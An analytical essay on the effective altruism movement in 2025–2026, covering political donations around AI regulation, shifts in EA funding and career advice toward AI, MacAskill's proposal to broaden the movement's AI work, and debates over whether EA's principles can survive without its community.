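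Much of this money went into the June primary for a congressional seat in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that Brockman wanted Bores to lose, while OpenAI's most generous employees gave to Bores and to groups backing him. The table combines figures from Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published their article, with Fearn's figures and the campaign totals compiled by Transformer.

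| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future and MAGA, Inc., a pro-Trump committee | $50 million |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC, another committee | $200,000 |
| OpenAI employees | Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress | $53,050 |
| OpenAI employees | Alex Bores's campaign | $50,000 |

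The employees' gifts add up to about $518,000, or roughly 1% of what the Brockmans gave. Most of it came from a few people. Two of the seven donors to Guardrails Alliance gave $205,000 between them, and the other five gave little more than $10,000 in total. Transformer's headline figure of $12.6 million in donations from OpenAI's employees includes a single gift of $12.5 million from Brockman.

In the Bores race itself, Leading the Future spent $6 million opposing Bores through an affiliated committee, about 20 times the nearly $300,000 that Guardrails Alliance spent supporting him. In Carrick Flynn's 2022 race, the outside money had favoured the candidate linked to EA.

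These donations show that some people inside OpenAI want stricter rules enough to give money to supporters of regulation. Anthropic employees who make similar donations may be sincere, but their giving matches that of their chief executive. The OpenAI donations are better evidence of conviction because the donors are publicly opposing their company's president.

None of these reports identifies the donors as effective altruists, and many people worry about AI without having heard of the movement, so it does not follow that effective altruism persuaded them. The local community did share their sympathies. Wiener had spoken at Mox, and in May EA SF was planning an event to support Bores's campaign. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that employees who donate speak only for themselves, and that the company has given nothing to political candidates or committees.

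### Local charities and the new donors

People with ties to the movement were also preparing for new donors. Chen opened another category of his essay prize to ideas for managing "the coming torrent of funding", and his organisations were setting up an animal welfare hub and a new fund. Longview Philanthropy was hiring in the Bay Area by May. After Anthropic's listing, Shultz wrote that the company now employed many very rich people who were effective altruists, were "hiding in plain sight", or were at least curious about the movement. He gave no numbers, and people who don't disclose their ties would be hard to count. The firmest figure is still the 60 or so current and former staff who have taken the 10% Pledge.

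Anthropic put $50 million for Bay Area charities into a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants across the region. The first four grants totalled $500,000, and their recipients included a free meals service and a winter shelter (San Francisco Foundation, 2026). Most donor-advised funds have no deadline for giving the money away, but the foundation is to distribute the rest of this one by the end of 2027, or about $3.6 million a month.

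GiveWell estimates that $50 million spent on malaria nets could be expected to save about 9,000 lives. An effective altruist would want to know why a meal or a shelter bed in San Francisco should come first. Anthropic's answer is that it owes something to its home. Dario and Daniela Amodei grew up in the city, and more than 2,500 of the company's employees work there. Daniela Amodei said she wanted the company's success to expand opportunity instead of widening existing gaps. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, welcomed the gift by saying, "Where you live matters." This conflicts with the principle of impartiality, which holds that where people live should not matter in deciding whom to help.

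## How far the movement's work has turned to AI

Effective altruists compare causes in order to choose between them, so most of them could end up working on one cause without abandoning their method. Suppose an extra $1 million does ten times as much good in cause A as in cause B. An impartial donor should keep giving to A until its best opportunities run out and the next million would do no more good there than in B. If A is a very large problem that few people work on, this may take many years, and B will get nothing from that donor until then. Will MacAskill compares the movement to Y Combinator, an American firm that will invest in start-ups from any industry but has recently backed mostly AI companies.

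Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, describes a further step that has less to do with evidence. People who decide that AI is the most important problem want more people working on it. Recruits join faster if nobody first asks them to think about global poverty, animal suffering and nuclear war, so AI safety organisations started to appeal to professionals who had never worked through those arguments. Reardon thinks the collapse of FTX sped this up. He considers this approach a worthwhile experiment, but fears that people will pursue respect and power and forget what they wanted them for.

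Some organisations have turned to AI much more than the members have, and in 2026 other causes are also getting more money than before.

### What members would prioritise

Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, reported ratings of each cause from about 1,850 respondents, on a scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Respondents could rate more than one cause as the top priority.

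| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Global health and poverty clearly led when the survey began in 2015. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020 and then diverged, and since 2022 only the ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen. Some of the change came from people switching causes. Rethink Priorities' *Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents to the 2019 survey had changed their focus since joining the movement, and that 57% of those had moved away from global poverty. About 24% of all respondents had therefore left the cause that most introductions to EA begin with.

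Survey respondents also said how they thought the movement should divide its resources. On average, they allocated 35% to long-term causes (including global catastrophes), 37% to helping people in the near term, 24% to helping animals in the near term and 10% to other causes, which adds up to 106%. Highly engaged respondents allocated 39% to long-term causes and 30% to people in the near term, while less engaged respondents allocated 30% and 46%.

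This gap has at least two possible explanations. People may come to care more about AI as they learn the arguments, or people who find the arguments unconvincing may leave the movement. Respondents also rated AI risks higher if they put great weight on the distant future or were comfortable supporting projects with a small chance of doing a great deal of good, and lower if they thought the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

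In 2024, the average member wanted funding split among several causes, and even highly engaged members would have given less than half of it to long-term causes. The survey predates the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so members may now favour AI more strongly.

### 80,000 Hours and Forethought

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still researched careers in many fields. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that people still had a chance to influence the laws and norms around it. 80,000 Hours kept its older articles online but said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI.

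A reader called Rocky replied that the movement could not easily replace a careers service that had spent 13 years refining its work and building trust. Rocky wanted the staff to keep a small version of the old service and launch the AI work under another name. A staff member answered that a second website would not solve the main problem, which was how to use their existing people and programmes. Their current website also failed to convey how urgent they thought AI was.

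80,000 Hours' job board kept a broader focus than the rest of the organisation until July 2026. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Junior jobs in those fields would stay, mainly because the board's manager hoped that people who took them would gain skills they could later use on AI.

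The manager reported that, since the first change, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, while 8% had clicked only or mostly on other jobs. This shows that the latest change will inconvenience few current users. It is weaker evidence of what people in the movement want, because 80,000 Hours had spent more than a year promoting work on AI, and people looking for other work had good reason to go elsewhere.

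The manager admitted that the decision could be wrong, and the board now links prominently to three other boards with more jobs outside AI. 80,000 Hours (2026) says in its latest strategy that it is "cause-neutral" and would change its work if AI stopped being the most pressing problem. Arden Koehler, who works there, wrote that it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind about how to do good while focusing enough to be effective.

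MacAskill's research organisations have also turned to AI. In 2018 he founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which supported academic work on how to use limited resources to do the most good. According to a commenter on Reardon's post, its annual fellowship paid for dozens of doctoral students to spend a month together in Oxford. The foundation closed in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. MacAskill then co-founded a new organisation called Forethought to study how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

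Other groups that asked which problems matter most have disappeared too. Forethought lists the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and a team at Open Philanthropy. Ozzie Gooen, a Forum contributor, heard that in mid-2025 Coefficient Giving also dissolved or restructured its team for comparing catastrophic risks, though he had seen no public announcement. These groups may have closed for reasons unrelated to the consensus on AI, but their closure leaves fewer people whose job is to check whether it is right.

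### Where the grants go

Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, according to Jacobin's count from a public database. The table compares how that money was divided with how survey respondents preferred to divide it.

| | Respondents' preferred share | Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term causes and catastrophic risks | 35% | 58% ($490 million) |
| People in the near term | 37% | 18% ($150 million, global health and development only) |
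| Animals and everything else | 34% | 24% ($200 million) |

The categories don't match exactly, because some of the last $200 million probably also went to helping people in the near term. Even so, the movement's largest grantmaker spent a far larger share of its money on long-term risks than the average respondent would have. Its AI grants have grown since then. In July 2026 a Pirate Wires headline reported a $160 million commitment to an organisation called Resolution, Coefficient Giving's largest AI research grant so far.

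That month Coefficient Giving also made a much larger commitment to global health, raising its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase to the prospect of more money later. When later donors fund the same programmes, the cheapest ways of saving lives will run out sooner, so Good Ventures can do more good by spending early. Charities also need time to hire people and expand into new regions before they can use larger sums.

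To spend this much, Coefficient Giving halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of global health grants. A grant now has to save a year of healthy life for about $100, up from the roughly $50 implied by the old standard. Its staff called the increase in spending a "one-off surge", so it is weak evidence of how they will divide their money in later years.

Belief in rapid AI progress was another reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving's staff think that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so rich that poor countries need much less aid. A dollar spent on vaccines or bed nets would then do more good today than in ten years.

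Coefficient Giving's staff had expected the original $175 million for GiveWell to be a little over 10% of their 2026 grants, according to the GiveWell blog, which implies a total of about $1.6 billion. Adding $825 million would raise the total to about $2.4 billion and GiveWell's share to roughly 41%. The true share will probably be lower, because Coefficient Giving is also spending more on AI and its other work. Its 2026 commitment to GiveWell is larger than all the grants Jacobin counted for 2025.

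GiveWell can probably use the money. It made $418 million in grants in 2025, passed $400 million halfway through 2026 and could reach or exceed $1 billion by the end of the year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

Funding for animal welfare is growing from a much smaller base. A commenter on Reardon's post reported that the EA Animal Welfare Fund raised over $10 million last year and now aims to raise $20 million a year. The commenter also wrote that Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, directed $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024.

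The growth in global health money may not last. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the expected funding as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share that donors will give away soon, and the share of those donations that will go to global health and wellbeing. If each were half what Coefficient Giving's staff expect, the field would get an eighth of the expected money. Some members also think the increase was a mistake. Eric Dalva argued on the Forum that money for AI, biosecurity or American democracy would do more good over ten years.

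### Why members outside AI notice less support

One member who works outside AI wrote in reply to Reardon that funding for such projects had "dried up", and that they found fewer grants to apply for than five years earlier. At EA Global, they spent most conversations discussing their work with people who could rarely help. They still wanted to use evidence to do a lot of good, but no longer felt that belonging to the community helped.

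Another commenter listed the growing budgets at GiveWell, Founders Pledge and the Animal Welfare Fund. The first admitted overstating the case, but said both could be right. The figures support this, because a cause's budget can grow without creating openings for individuals. In 2026 GiveWell directed $10.2 million to Fortify Health, which adds iron to wheat flour in India. The same sum would pay for about 200 fellowships of $50,000, but GiveWell's researchers expect the flour to reach about 30 million people a year. A donor who cares about cost-effectiveness could easily prefer the flour, which would not help a doctoral student looking for a fellowship.

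Grants also tend to get larger as funders grow. If GiveWell's 79 researchers direct $1 billion this year, they will average almost $13 million each, which leaves little time for small grants. In *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), the chief executive of Fortify Health warned that the money could go mainly to large international charities, which already have the staff and systems to spend it, and he wanted funders to reserve some for small and medium-sized organisations. His worry carries some weight because he disclosed that his charity stood to benefit from GiveWell's growth. GiveWell still makes some small grants, and the commenter who listed the budgets found two under $100,000 in 2026.

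There are still jobs outside AI, but people increasingly find them outside the 80,000 Hours job board. The careers service Probably Good posted 148 jobs in four days and classed only ten as AI safety. GiveWell's research team has doubled in two years. An experienced vaccine specialist can find more work in these places than on the 80,000 Hours board, and may learn more at a global health conference than at EA Global. Global health can therefore do well while the people working on it have less reason to take part in the wider community.

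Researchers who compare causes, or study how to do so, have lost more than this, because a grant for bed nets can't replace the old Forethought fellowship. But the comparison with five years ago may exaggerate the decline, since grants were unusually plentiful in 2021 and 2022.

The split also affects organisers. One commenter said that half of their potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped, so few events suit both. Reardon replied that EA should be a place where people form their views by hearing such disagreements. This may work better for students than for a malaria researcher who already knows what she wants to work on.

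### The charge that the movement funds itself

Jacob Davis's main complaint in Jacobin is that most EA money now supports an insular subculture linked to the technology industry. He cites the 58% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants that went to long-term risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and argues that this money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a "self-selecting community of EA researchers and activists".

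These figures sort grants by cause and don't show who received the money. A grant for AI safety might go to a fellowship run and attended by effective altruists, or to a university researcher with no interest in the movement. Davis's description is plausible for much of the field, given how many AI safety organisations share staff, friends and donors, but totals by cause can't show how much.

Coefficient Giving is also only one funder, and the comparison depends heavily on which others are included. Suppose that $100 million of GiveWell's $418 million in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving and is already counted in Coefficient Giving's $150 million for global health. Adding the other $318 million would raise the global health total to $468 million, almost as much as the $490 million for long-term risks. This calculation favours global health, because it includes GiveWell's other donors but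 no other donors to AI safety.

Davis also argues that AI safety no longer meets the movement's own criteria. He thinks nobody has a workable technical plan for making AI safe, that much safety research also makes AI more powerful, and that a field whose leading company is worth $1.5 trillion can hardly be neglected. The second objection is serious, and many effective altruists make it too. In the third, he confuses spending on AI with spending on safety. Investors value Anthropic for the profits they expect it to make, and 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the worst risks from AI.

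A fair count would start with a complete list of grants, which is now harder to get. Coefficient Giving published an overview under its old name but now shows only selected grants, according to a reply to Dalva. Volunteers and researchers who compile public totals have to work around such gaps. Readers of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more that year than the tally showed, enough to change many of the conclusions. They also wanted the tally to include Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge.

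The count would then need a rule for what makes a recipient part of EA. Many people with ties to the movement avoid the name, so counting only organisations that call themselves EA would miss some. The count would also need to allow for recipients that pass the money on. GiveWell is an EA organisation, so the $1 billion would be the clearest case of EA funding itself if the count stopped at the first recipient. But the money goes on to pay for vaccination teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and antibiotics for infants in Burkina Faso. Davis's charge is about who benefits, so final use is the better test, and the $1 billion then counts against him.

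### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill also thinks the movement has gone wrong, but he wants it to take on more questions about AI. His October 2025 essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, describes two common attitudes. Some people, many of them working on AI safety, think EA served its purpose by spotting the danger early and can now fade away. Others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and giving. MacAskill proposes instead that the movement help the whole of society through the arrival of AGI while continuing its existing work.

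He would add to the current causes several questions that few people study:

- whether AI systems can suffer, and what rights they should have
- what character an AI should have
- how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power
- how to limit persuasion and manipulation by AI
- who should govern the resources of outer space

He suggested that topics outside the established causes should make up 30% or more of introductory courses, and that about 15% of members should work mainly on them, rising to 30% or more. At least seven of the 11 areas he would add to the usual list are about AI. His plan would therefore do more to broaden the movement's AI work than to reduce AI's dominance.

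MacAskill's main reason is neglect. New researchers in technical AI safety can choose from several fellowships, and he estimates that some employers pay them around $1 million a year to start, including shares. Almost nobody trains people to work on the rights of AI systems. He also thinks new questions would revive a community that has become "intellectually adrift". The timing also suits students, because a 20-year-old who needs three years of preparation might start work on AI safety too late to affect the first AGI, but society would still have to decide how to treat AI systems afterwards.

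He also wants leaders to worry less about growth and more about culture. In a footnote he borrows a formula from economics:

value = A × money^a × labour^(1−a)

Here A stands for the movement's culture, knowledge and institutions, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much money matters relative to labour. If money and labour both double, the value produced doubles, and a 10% improvement in A is worth twice as much as before. MacAskill notes that returns eventually diminish, which would make the gain smaller. But on this argument, how well members choose their projects still seems to matter more as more money arrives.

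Nick Laing replied that the movement can succeed without constant new ideas. He pointed to its progress against factory farming and to the $310 million GiveWell raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He also warned against moving people away from work they had spent years learning. MacAskill agreed that these were real achievements, but he thinks the next two decades could bring more change than the last two centuries, so the right priorities are unlikely to stay the same. He gave environmentalists who oppose nuclear power as an example of a movement stuck with old ideas.

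Wei Dai, who does not call himself an effective altruist, thinks some of these problems may be impossible to solve without pausing AI development for decades. Knowing whether an AI can suffer, for example, may require a theory of consciousness. He objects that if the movement builds careers around these problems, people whose income and status depend on having promising solutions might resist a pause.

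MacAskill replied that even partial progress is valuable and that short delays bring the largest gains. On his simplest assumption, extending the final burst of AI progress from six months to a year is as valuable as extending it from one decade to two, and much easier to achieve. Dai disagreed, partly because success may require solving several problems at once. Suppose people have a 50% chance of solving a problem without a pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance of failure.

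| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving four, if all are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| One year | 53% | 8% |
| Ten years | 75% | 32% |
| Twenty years | 88% | 59% |

With one problem, the first decade helps twice as much as the second, but with four, the second helps slightly more and a one-year pause achieves little. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a good future requires solving all of these problems or only some, which nobody knows. Another reader, Michael Dickens, asked why MacAskill, who said he favoured a pause, did not put preparing for one near the top of his list.

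Raymond D, who works on some of the proposed topics, worried about who would join. He thought effective altruists tend to reason about individuals and total welfare, and could miss how AI changes cultures and institutions. He didn't think he would want to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned towards judging acts by their consequences.

MacAskill has an interest in the outcome, because Forethought works on many of these questions. In 2026 he published papers on the character of AI systems and on practical projects to prepare for AGI, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. He admitted that there are few organisations to join in the new fields, and expected most people to work elsewhere until those fields develop. The character of AI is partly an exception, because Joe Carlsmith and Amanda Askell already work on it at Anthropic. People who want to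 shape how a leading model behaves will often need a job at the company that trains it, so this part of MacAskill's plan could send still more of the movement's members to AI companies.

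## Can the principles survive without the community?

Members can keep EA's values and still stop expecting the community to help them. If many do, groups and conferences will shrink, and the ideas may fade too. The question of whether the principles can survive has three parts, which people tend to argue about as one: whether anyone can state the principles without a community, whether institutions can practise them, and whether new people will go on learning them.

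Anyone can state the four principles, which fit in a paragraph. Peter Singer published his drowning child argument 37 years before Giving What We Can began. In his reply to the movement's political critics, he recalled that the students he met at Oxford were trying to answer a simple question and had no plan to start a movement.

Institutions can also practise most of the principles. GiveWell is two years older than the Oxford community, and a donor can use its research without joining anything. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the movement's activity, but one Forum contributor has the impression that its leaders don't claim to be especially committed to EA or feel answerable to its members. They can still turn a principle into a rule, as they did when they required global health grants to save a year of healthy life for about $100. A new employee can apply that rule without having read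 Singer. But the people in charge can also change the rule, and someone has to persuade their successors that it is a good one.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about how people come to hold the principles, and whether the present community helps.

### Promoting the ideas without the people

Some people who want to separate EA's ideas from its community have spent years building that community. Andy Masley directed the EA group in Washington, DC, and Coefficient Giving now funds his writing, according to his website. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) compares effective altruism with other ideas that have influenced him, such as W. V. Quine's philosophy and the economics of markets. He can explain why capitalism is useful without telling readers to trust capitalists. Similarly, when he meets someone who is into EA, he learns only that they will have a lot to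 talk about. He would like people to stop describing EA as a community, because he thinks many people keep quiet about ideas they value for fear of having to defend everyone who holds them.

A member who had gone to graduate school at RAND made a more practical argument soon after FTX collapsed. Students at RAND could leave their wallets on their desks, partly because the building had security cameras. Somebody also checked their time sheets, and one student had to explain billing two 16-hour days in a week. Effective altruists trusted one another just as freely, but nobody was checking. The writer thought trust without checks could work only in a small group, because once a movement has money to hand out, people can gain a lot by claiming to share its values. A large community could restore trust by giving people credentials or centralising power more, but the writer thought that would amount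 to building a church.

The writer preferred to give up on a single global community. People would keep their friends and local meetups but stop thinking of themselves as "EAs", and organisers would stop recruiting on campuses. Conferences for particular causes or careers would replace EA Global, and most people would pay to attend. People would also pay for their own social lives. For example, someone who earns $80,000 and gives away a tenth of it might send $1,000 of that $8,000 to a fund for local events. The writer would treat the $1,000 as a personal expense that should come out of the other $72,000, leaving the full $8,000 for charities.

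Another member thought that building a community around an ideology damages both. Salsa dancers share a hobby and algebraic geometers share a field, but some effective altruists find their friends, partners, jobs and grants in the same community. A researcher who stopped believing that AI was dangerous could lose all of these at once, which is a strong reason to keep believing it. This member wanted to split the movement into a campaign to improve ordinary charities, an incubator for neglected causes, and several scientific fields. A donor could then learn that some charities do far more good than others without having to take a view on the distant future.

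Some people find it painful to leave effective altruism. *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, in The New Atlantis, reports that exiles from the movement's stranger side, which it calls "Weird EA", describe leaving as more like losing a religion than changing their minds. These accounts don't show how common the experience is, because unhappy people are more likely to tell such stories.

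A reader from outside the movement's main cities objected to the plan to give up the global community, arguing that close friendships keep people involved in any voluntary cause. Everyone the reader knew who worked full-time at an EA organisation credited EA Global conferences with drawing them in for the long term. The writer answered that communities in London, Washington and the Bay Area could afford their own events. They probably could, but people in those cities need the help least. Someone in a town with no other effective altruists would lose one of the few ways to meet any.

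Masley's account of EA also makes the ideas sound hard to teach. He thinks it is a mistake to say EA is just about doing the most good. He describes a cluster of ideas about ethics, markets, evolution, history and the minds of animals and machines, and says it looks "completely insane" to anyone who sees only the conclusions. A reader can learn the four principles in a minute, but learning this whole cluster would take much longer.

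Masley hopes that good writing can teach the principles. That worked for him, since he discovered the ideas through Singer in 2009 and EA itself through another philosopher, Derek Parfit, in 2013. Olvera also began with a book, but within months she had arranged to fly from her diplomatic post in west Africa to the movement's 2017 conference in California. Books clearly reach some people, but nobody can count the readers who agreed and then did nothing. A local group might have helped them to act.

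### The community as a place to learn judgment

Matt Reardon, the former 80,000 Hours adviser, thinks the community teaches something that jobs and books do not. When Reardon asks the people he most admires how they started, they usually say they wanted to do good and to understand how. They read Singer and the early 80,000 Hours articles, and argued about puzzles such as Pascal's Mugging (whether to give money to a stranger who promises an enormous reward but is almost certainly lying). They built their own picture of the world, and they "believe in the tools more than the conclusions".

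This would matter most if the facts changed. Suppose one AI safety researcher answered a job advertisement and another chose the field after comparing it with several others. If somebody proved tomorrow that advanced AI would be safe, the first would probably look for another job in technology. Reardon expects the second to start reading about animal welfare the next day. He also thinks the movement needs newcomers who will tell its founders they are wrong, and doubts that it can find them by offering comfortable, well-defined research jobs.

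Reardon's evidence is weak. Most people who lead AI safety organisations in 2026 probably entered the field when Singer and 80,000 Hours were the usual way in, so they would tell him the same story even if other routes worked just as well. He is also starting a project to revive in-person EA groups, and he advertised for a co-founder in the same post.

One commenter doubted that a movement could keep people who believe in the tools more than the conclusions while treating AI safety as a settled conclusion. People who care about the tools will want to reopen the question, and everyone else can join the AI safety community. In other replies, Reardon said he wants to help people use the tools well and won't judge their use of them by the conclusions they reach. As an organiser, he can follow that rule himself, but many of the funders and employers he works among have already chosen a conclusion.

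Another commenter questioned Reardon's plan by quoting the argument that a community which took twenty years to form cannot regrow in another twenty, because the people and circumstances that produced it have gone. This is also a reason for caution about letting the community fade. Members could still disband it later, but if it fades and the ideas turn out to need it, nobody may be able to rebuild it.

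Zach Robinson had set out a similar view in 2024, when he became CEA's chief executive. Under his "principles-first" approach, CEA promotes the four principles and supports people who take them seriously, whatever cause they choose, while other organisations recruit for particular causes. He thinks both kinds of work should exist.

Robinson's career is his best evidence. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson then took a research job at Open Philanthropy. He had not heard of it or of effective altruism until his friend told him it was hiring. At first he saw AI safety as a delusion of privileged technology workers. He changed his mind after many hours of talking with people who shared his principles but disagreed with him about causes, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. He listened to their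 arguments about AI because he trusted their motives, and that kind of trust is harder for an author to earn. But he began these conversations after taking a job, not after joining a student group. His story suggests that people need others to talk to in order to change their minds, though it doesn't show that they need a movement.

A broad movement also introduces people who would otherwise never meet. Robinson reports that AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal welfare campaigners how to persuade companies to adopt voluntary standards, and doubts that the two groups would have worked together without EA.

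CEA gives some causes more attention than others, even though it is principles-first. At EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage sessions were about EA in general. Of the sessions on particular causes, 64% were about reducing existential risk, 21% were about global health and development, and 15% were about animal welfare. Existential risk took up about 43% of all main-stage sessions. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, although he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

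He also described how CEA might mislead itself. Its staff give weight to the views of the movement's leaders, whom they survey at the Meta Coordination Forum. If leaders favour work on existential risk, the organisers may invite more people who do that work, and the next survey will show even stronger support. He rejected following the average member's opinion instead, because he sees the community as CEA's team and not as its customers.

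A reader worried more about funders. The reader wrote that existential risk did not become more important when Sam Bankman-Fried started giving money away, but that CEA's funding affects who wants to work there, and so which experts its staff trust. The reader suggested that funders who want to recruit people for one cause should say so instead of calling it general EA, and that nobody should judge local organisers by the causes their members choose.

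### The charge that the community is wearing the principles away

Harri Besceli used to judge organisers in roughly that way. He managed CEA's grants for local groups from 2018 to 2021, and later worked at the EA Infrastructure Fund until March 2026. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli (2026) explains that he and his colleagues decided whether to renew a grant mainly by looking for group members who had found potentially high-impact jobs. He now thinks this was a mistake.

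An organiser whose next grant depends on examples of students getting impressive jobs will find it hard to give neutral advice to a student choosing between an AI safety fellowship and a career in teaching. Besceli writes that he would be wary of a university careers adviser whose own job depended on where students ended up. He doesn't know how much harm assessing organisers this way has done, and he believes, but isn't certain, that it is still fairly common.

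He blames CEA's focus on growth, which he thinks it learned from start-ups. Start-ups have goals they can count, such as revenue, but nobody can count how well a community looks for the truth, so CEA counts things like career changes and attendance. Once people work towards a number, it stops being a good measure of what they wanted. He argues that if CEA's staff already know which careers they hope people will enter, "How can I do the most good?" is no longer an open question.

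Groups can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people join a group and all of them accept EA principles, but only 60 accept its usual conclusions about causes. Each year 10% of the people who accept the conclusions leave. So do 30% of the people who don't, because they feel less at home and hear about fewer jobs. About 44 people who accept the conclusions and 14 who don't would remain after three years, so agreement would rise from 60% to 76%. An outsider might think the evidence had persuaded people. Besceli thinks recruiting for growth speeds this up, because people who already agree are the easiest to attract.

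Besceli also argues that CEA's leaders have treated the FTX scandal largely as damage to EA's brand, to be repaired through better communications. He sees it as a loss of trust that was at least partly deserved, since many of the movement's leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried. He thinks restoring that trust would take better governance, more openness and clearer accountability, and that a campaign with a positive message could make things worse by driving away people who care most about accuracy.

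Shelby McIntyre, who worked at CEA for eight months, thought its staff had taken the scandal very seriously and that at some point people had to accept there was "1 bad actor" and move on. But leaders also failed to act on early warnings about Bankman-Fried, and that failure needs its own remedy.

Other replies to Besceli defended CEA's methods. Tristan Katz, who organises in Switzerland, compared organisers to science teachers, who can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, encourage students to question it, and still recommend careers in climate research. Another reader asked whether effective altruists should be as sure of their answers as a biology teacher is about cells. Katz decided that economics or conservation biology was a closer comparison. A third reader objected that the arguments for AI catastrophe fall well short of the standard of economics, since economists vigorously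 dispute them.

The comparison works better for some of the movement's conclusions than for others. Researchers have run many good trials of bed nets, and a teacher could reasonably present those results as settled. The case for putting AI first depends on forecasts and on how much weight a person gives to future generations, so an organiser who teaches it as settled leaves out the part newcomers most need to argue about.

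CEA already has some safeguards. Admission to EA Global depends on the principles, so staff can accept people who work on unusual causes. Moderators don't approve or reject Forum posts by cause. Besceli welcomes these rules and the movement's contests for the best criticism of itself, but calls them patches. He points out that it is hard to tell someone who understands the principles from someone who has read the right books and worked at the right places.

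Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, told Besceli that questions help no one unless people act on them. She agreed that every measure has drawbacks, and asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. The philosopher Richard Chappell added that if EA is working well, failing to grow would be a serious mistake. But CEA still tracks its most committed members by their jobs, which is close to the measure Besceli regrets using. McCurdy could test his worry with an anonymous survey asking organisers whether they have ever steered someone towards a job to impress a funder.

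Besceli's account of the grants programme is strong evidence because he is criticising his own decisions. His broader claim that EA is "dying" relies more on evidence from his friends and social media, including a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% said that EA was an ideology. By contrast, Arden Koehler, who has also been involved for a long time, saw that the long-standing members she knows have stopped going to local groups and posting on the Forum, but still do the work, donate, and spend much of their time with one another reasoning about how to do good.

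Another reader, ElliotTep, explained why both could be right. Experienced members socialise privately with friends and colleagues, so public events end up serving newcomers. In that case the principles may be strong among experienced members but harder for newcomers to learn. This is closer to Besceli's concern than to Koehler's optimism, because newcomers rarely meet the people who could best teach them the principles.

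Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the movement might end up mainly as a source of recruits for Anthropic. He saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Denkenberger replied that Anthropic's vacancies are a tiny share of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends. Michael Dickens agreed that Anthropic was not yet EA's cultural centre but thought it could become so if its staff supplied most of the movement's money.

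### Critics of the principles themselves

Some outsiders think that the community matters less than the ideas, which they consider either borrowed or harmful. The economist Elizabeth Scharpf argues that they are borrowed. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before anyone used the name "effective altruism". Duflo and Banerjee helped found a research centre for such trials in 2003, and all three won a Nobel Prize in 2019. Scharpf was among the students who measured how people in Ghana, Senegal and Kenya responded to malaria nets and deworming programmes. She says that early EA evaluators relied heavily on this work and repackaged it for technology donors.

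Scharpf is right that the evidence came first, which supports the view that the ideas can do without the community. If every EA group closed, economists would still run trials and compare costs. But a trial can only show what a dollar buys, not that a person ought to give away a tenth of their salary or that a child in Kenya matters as much as a neighbour's. Scharpf ends by suggesting that the clever people trying to save future generations turn to "very real problems in Silicon Valley's own backyard". An effective altruist would ask whether the same effort could do more good elsewhere, and her article shows that someone can know the economics well without sharing the principle of impartiality.

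In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) studied what effective altruists do with such numbers. They combined three earlier research projects, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety, drawing on about 217 interviews in all, many with scientists and officials outside the movement. They call the making of rankings and cost estimates "philanthropic metric work", and argue that effective altruists use it to claim authority over fields in which they have no training.

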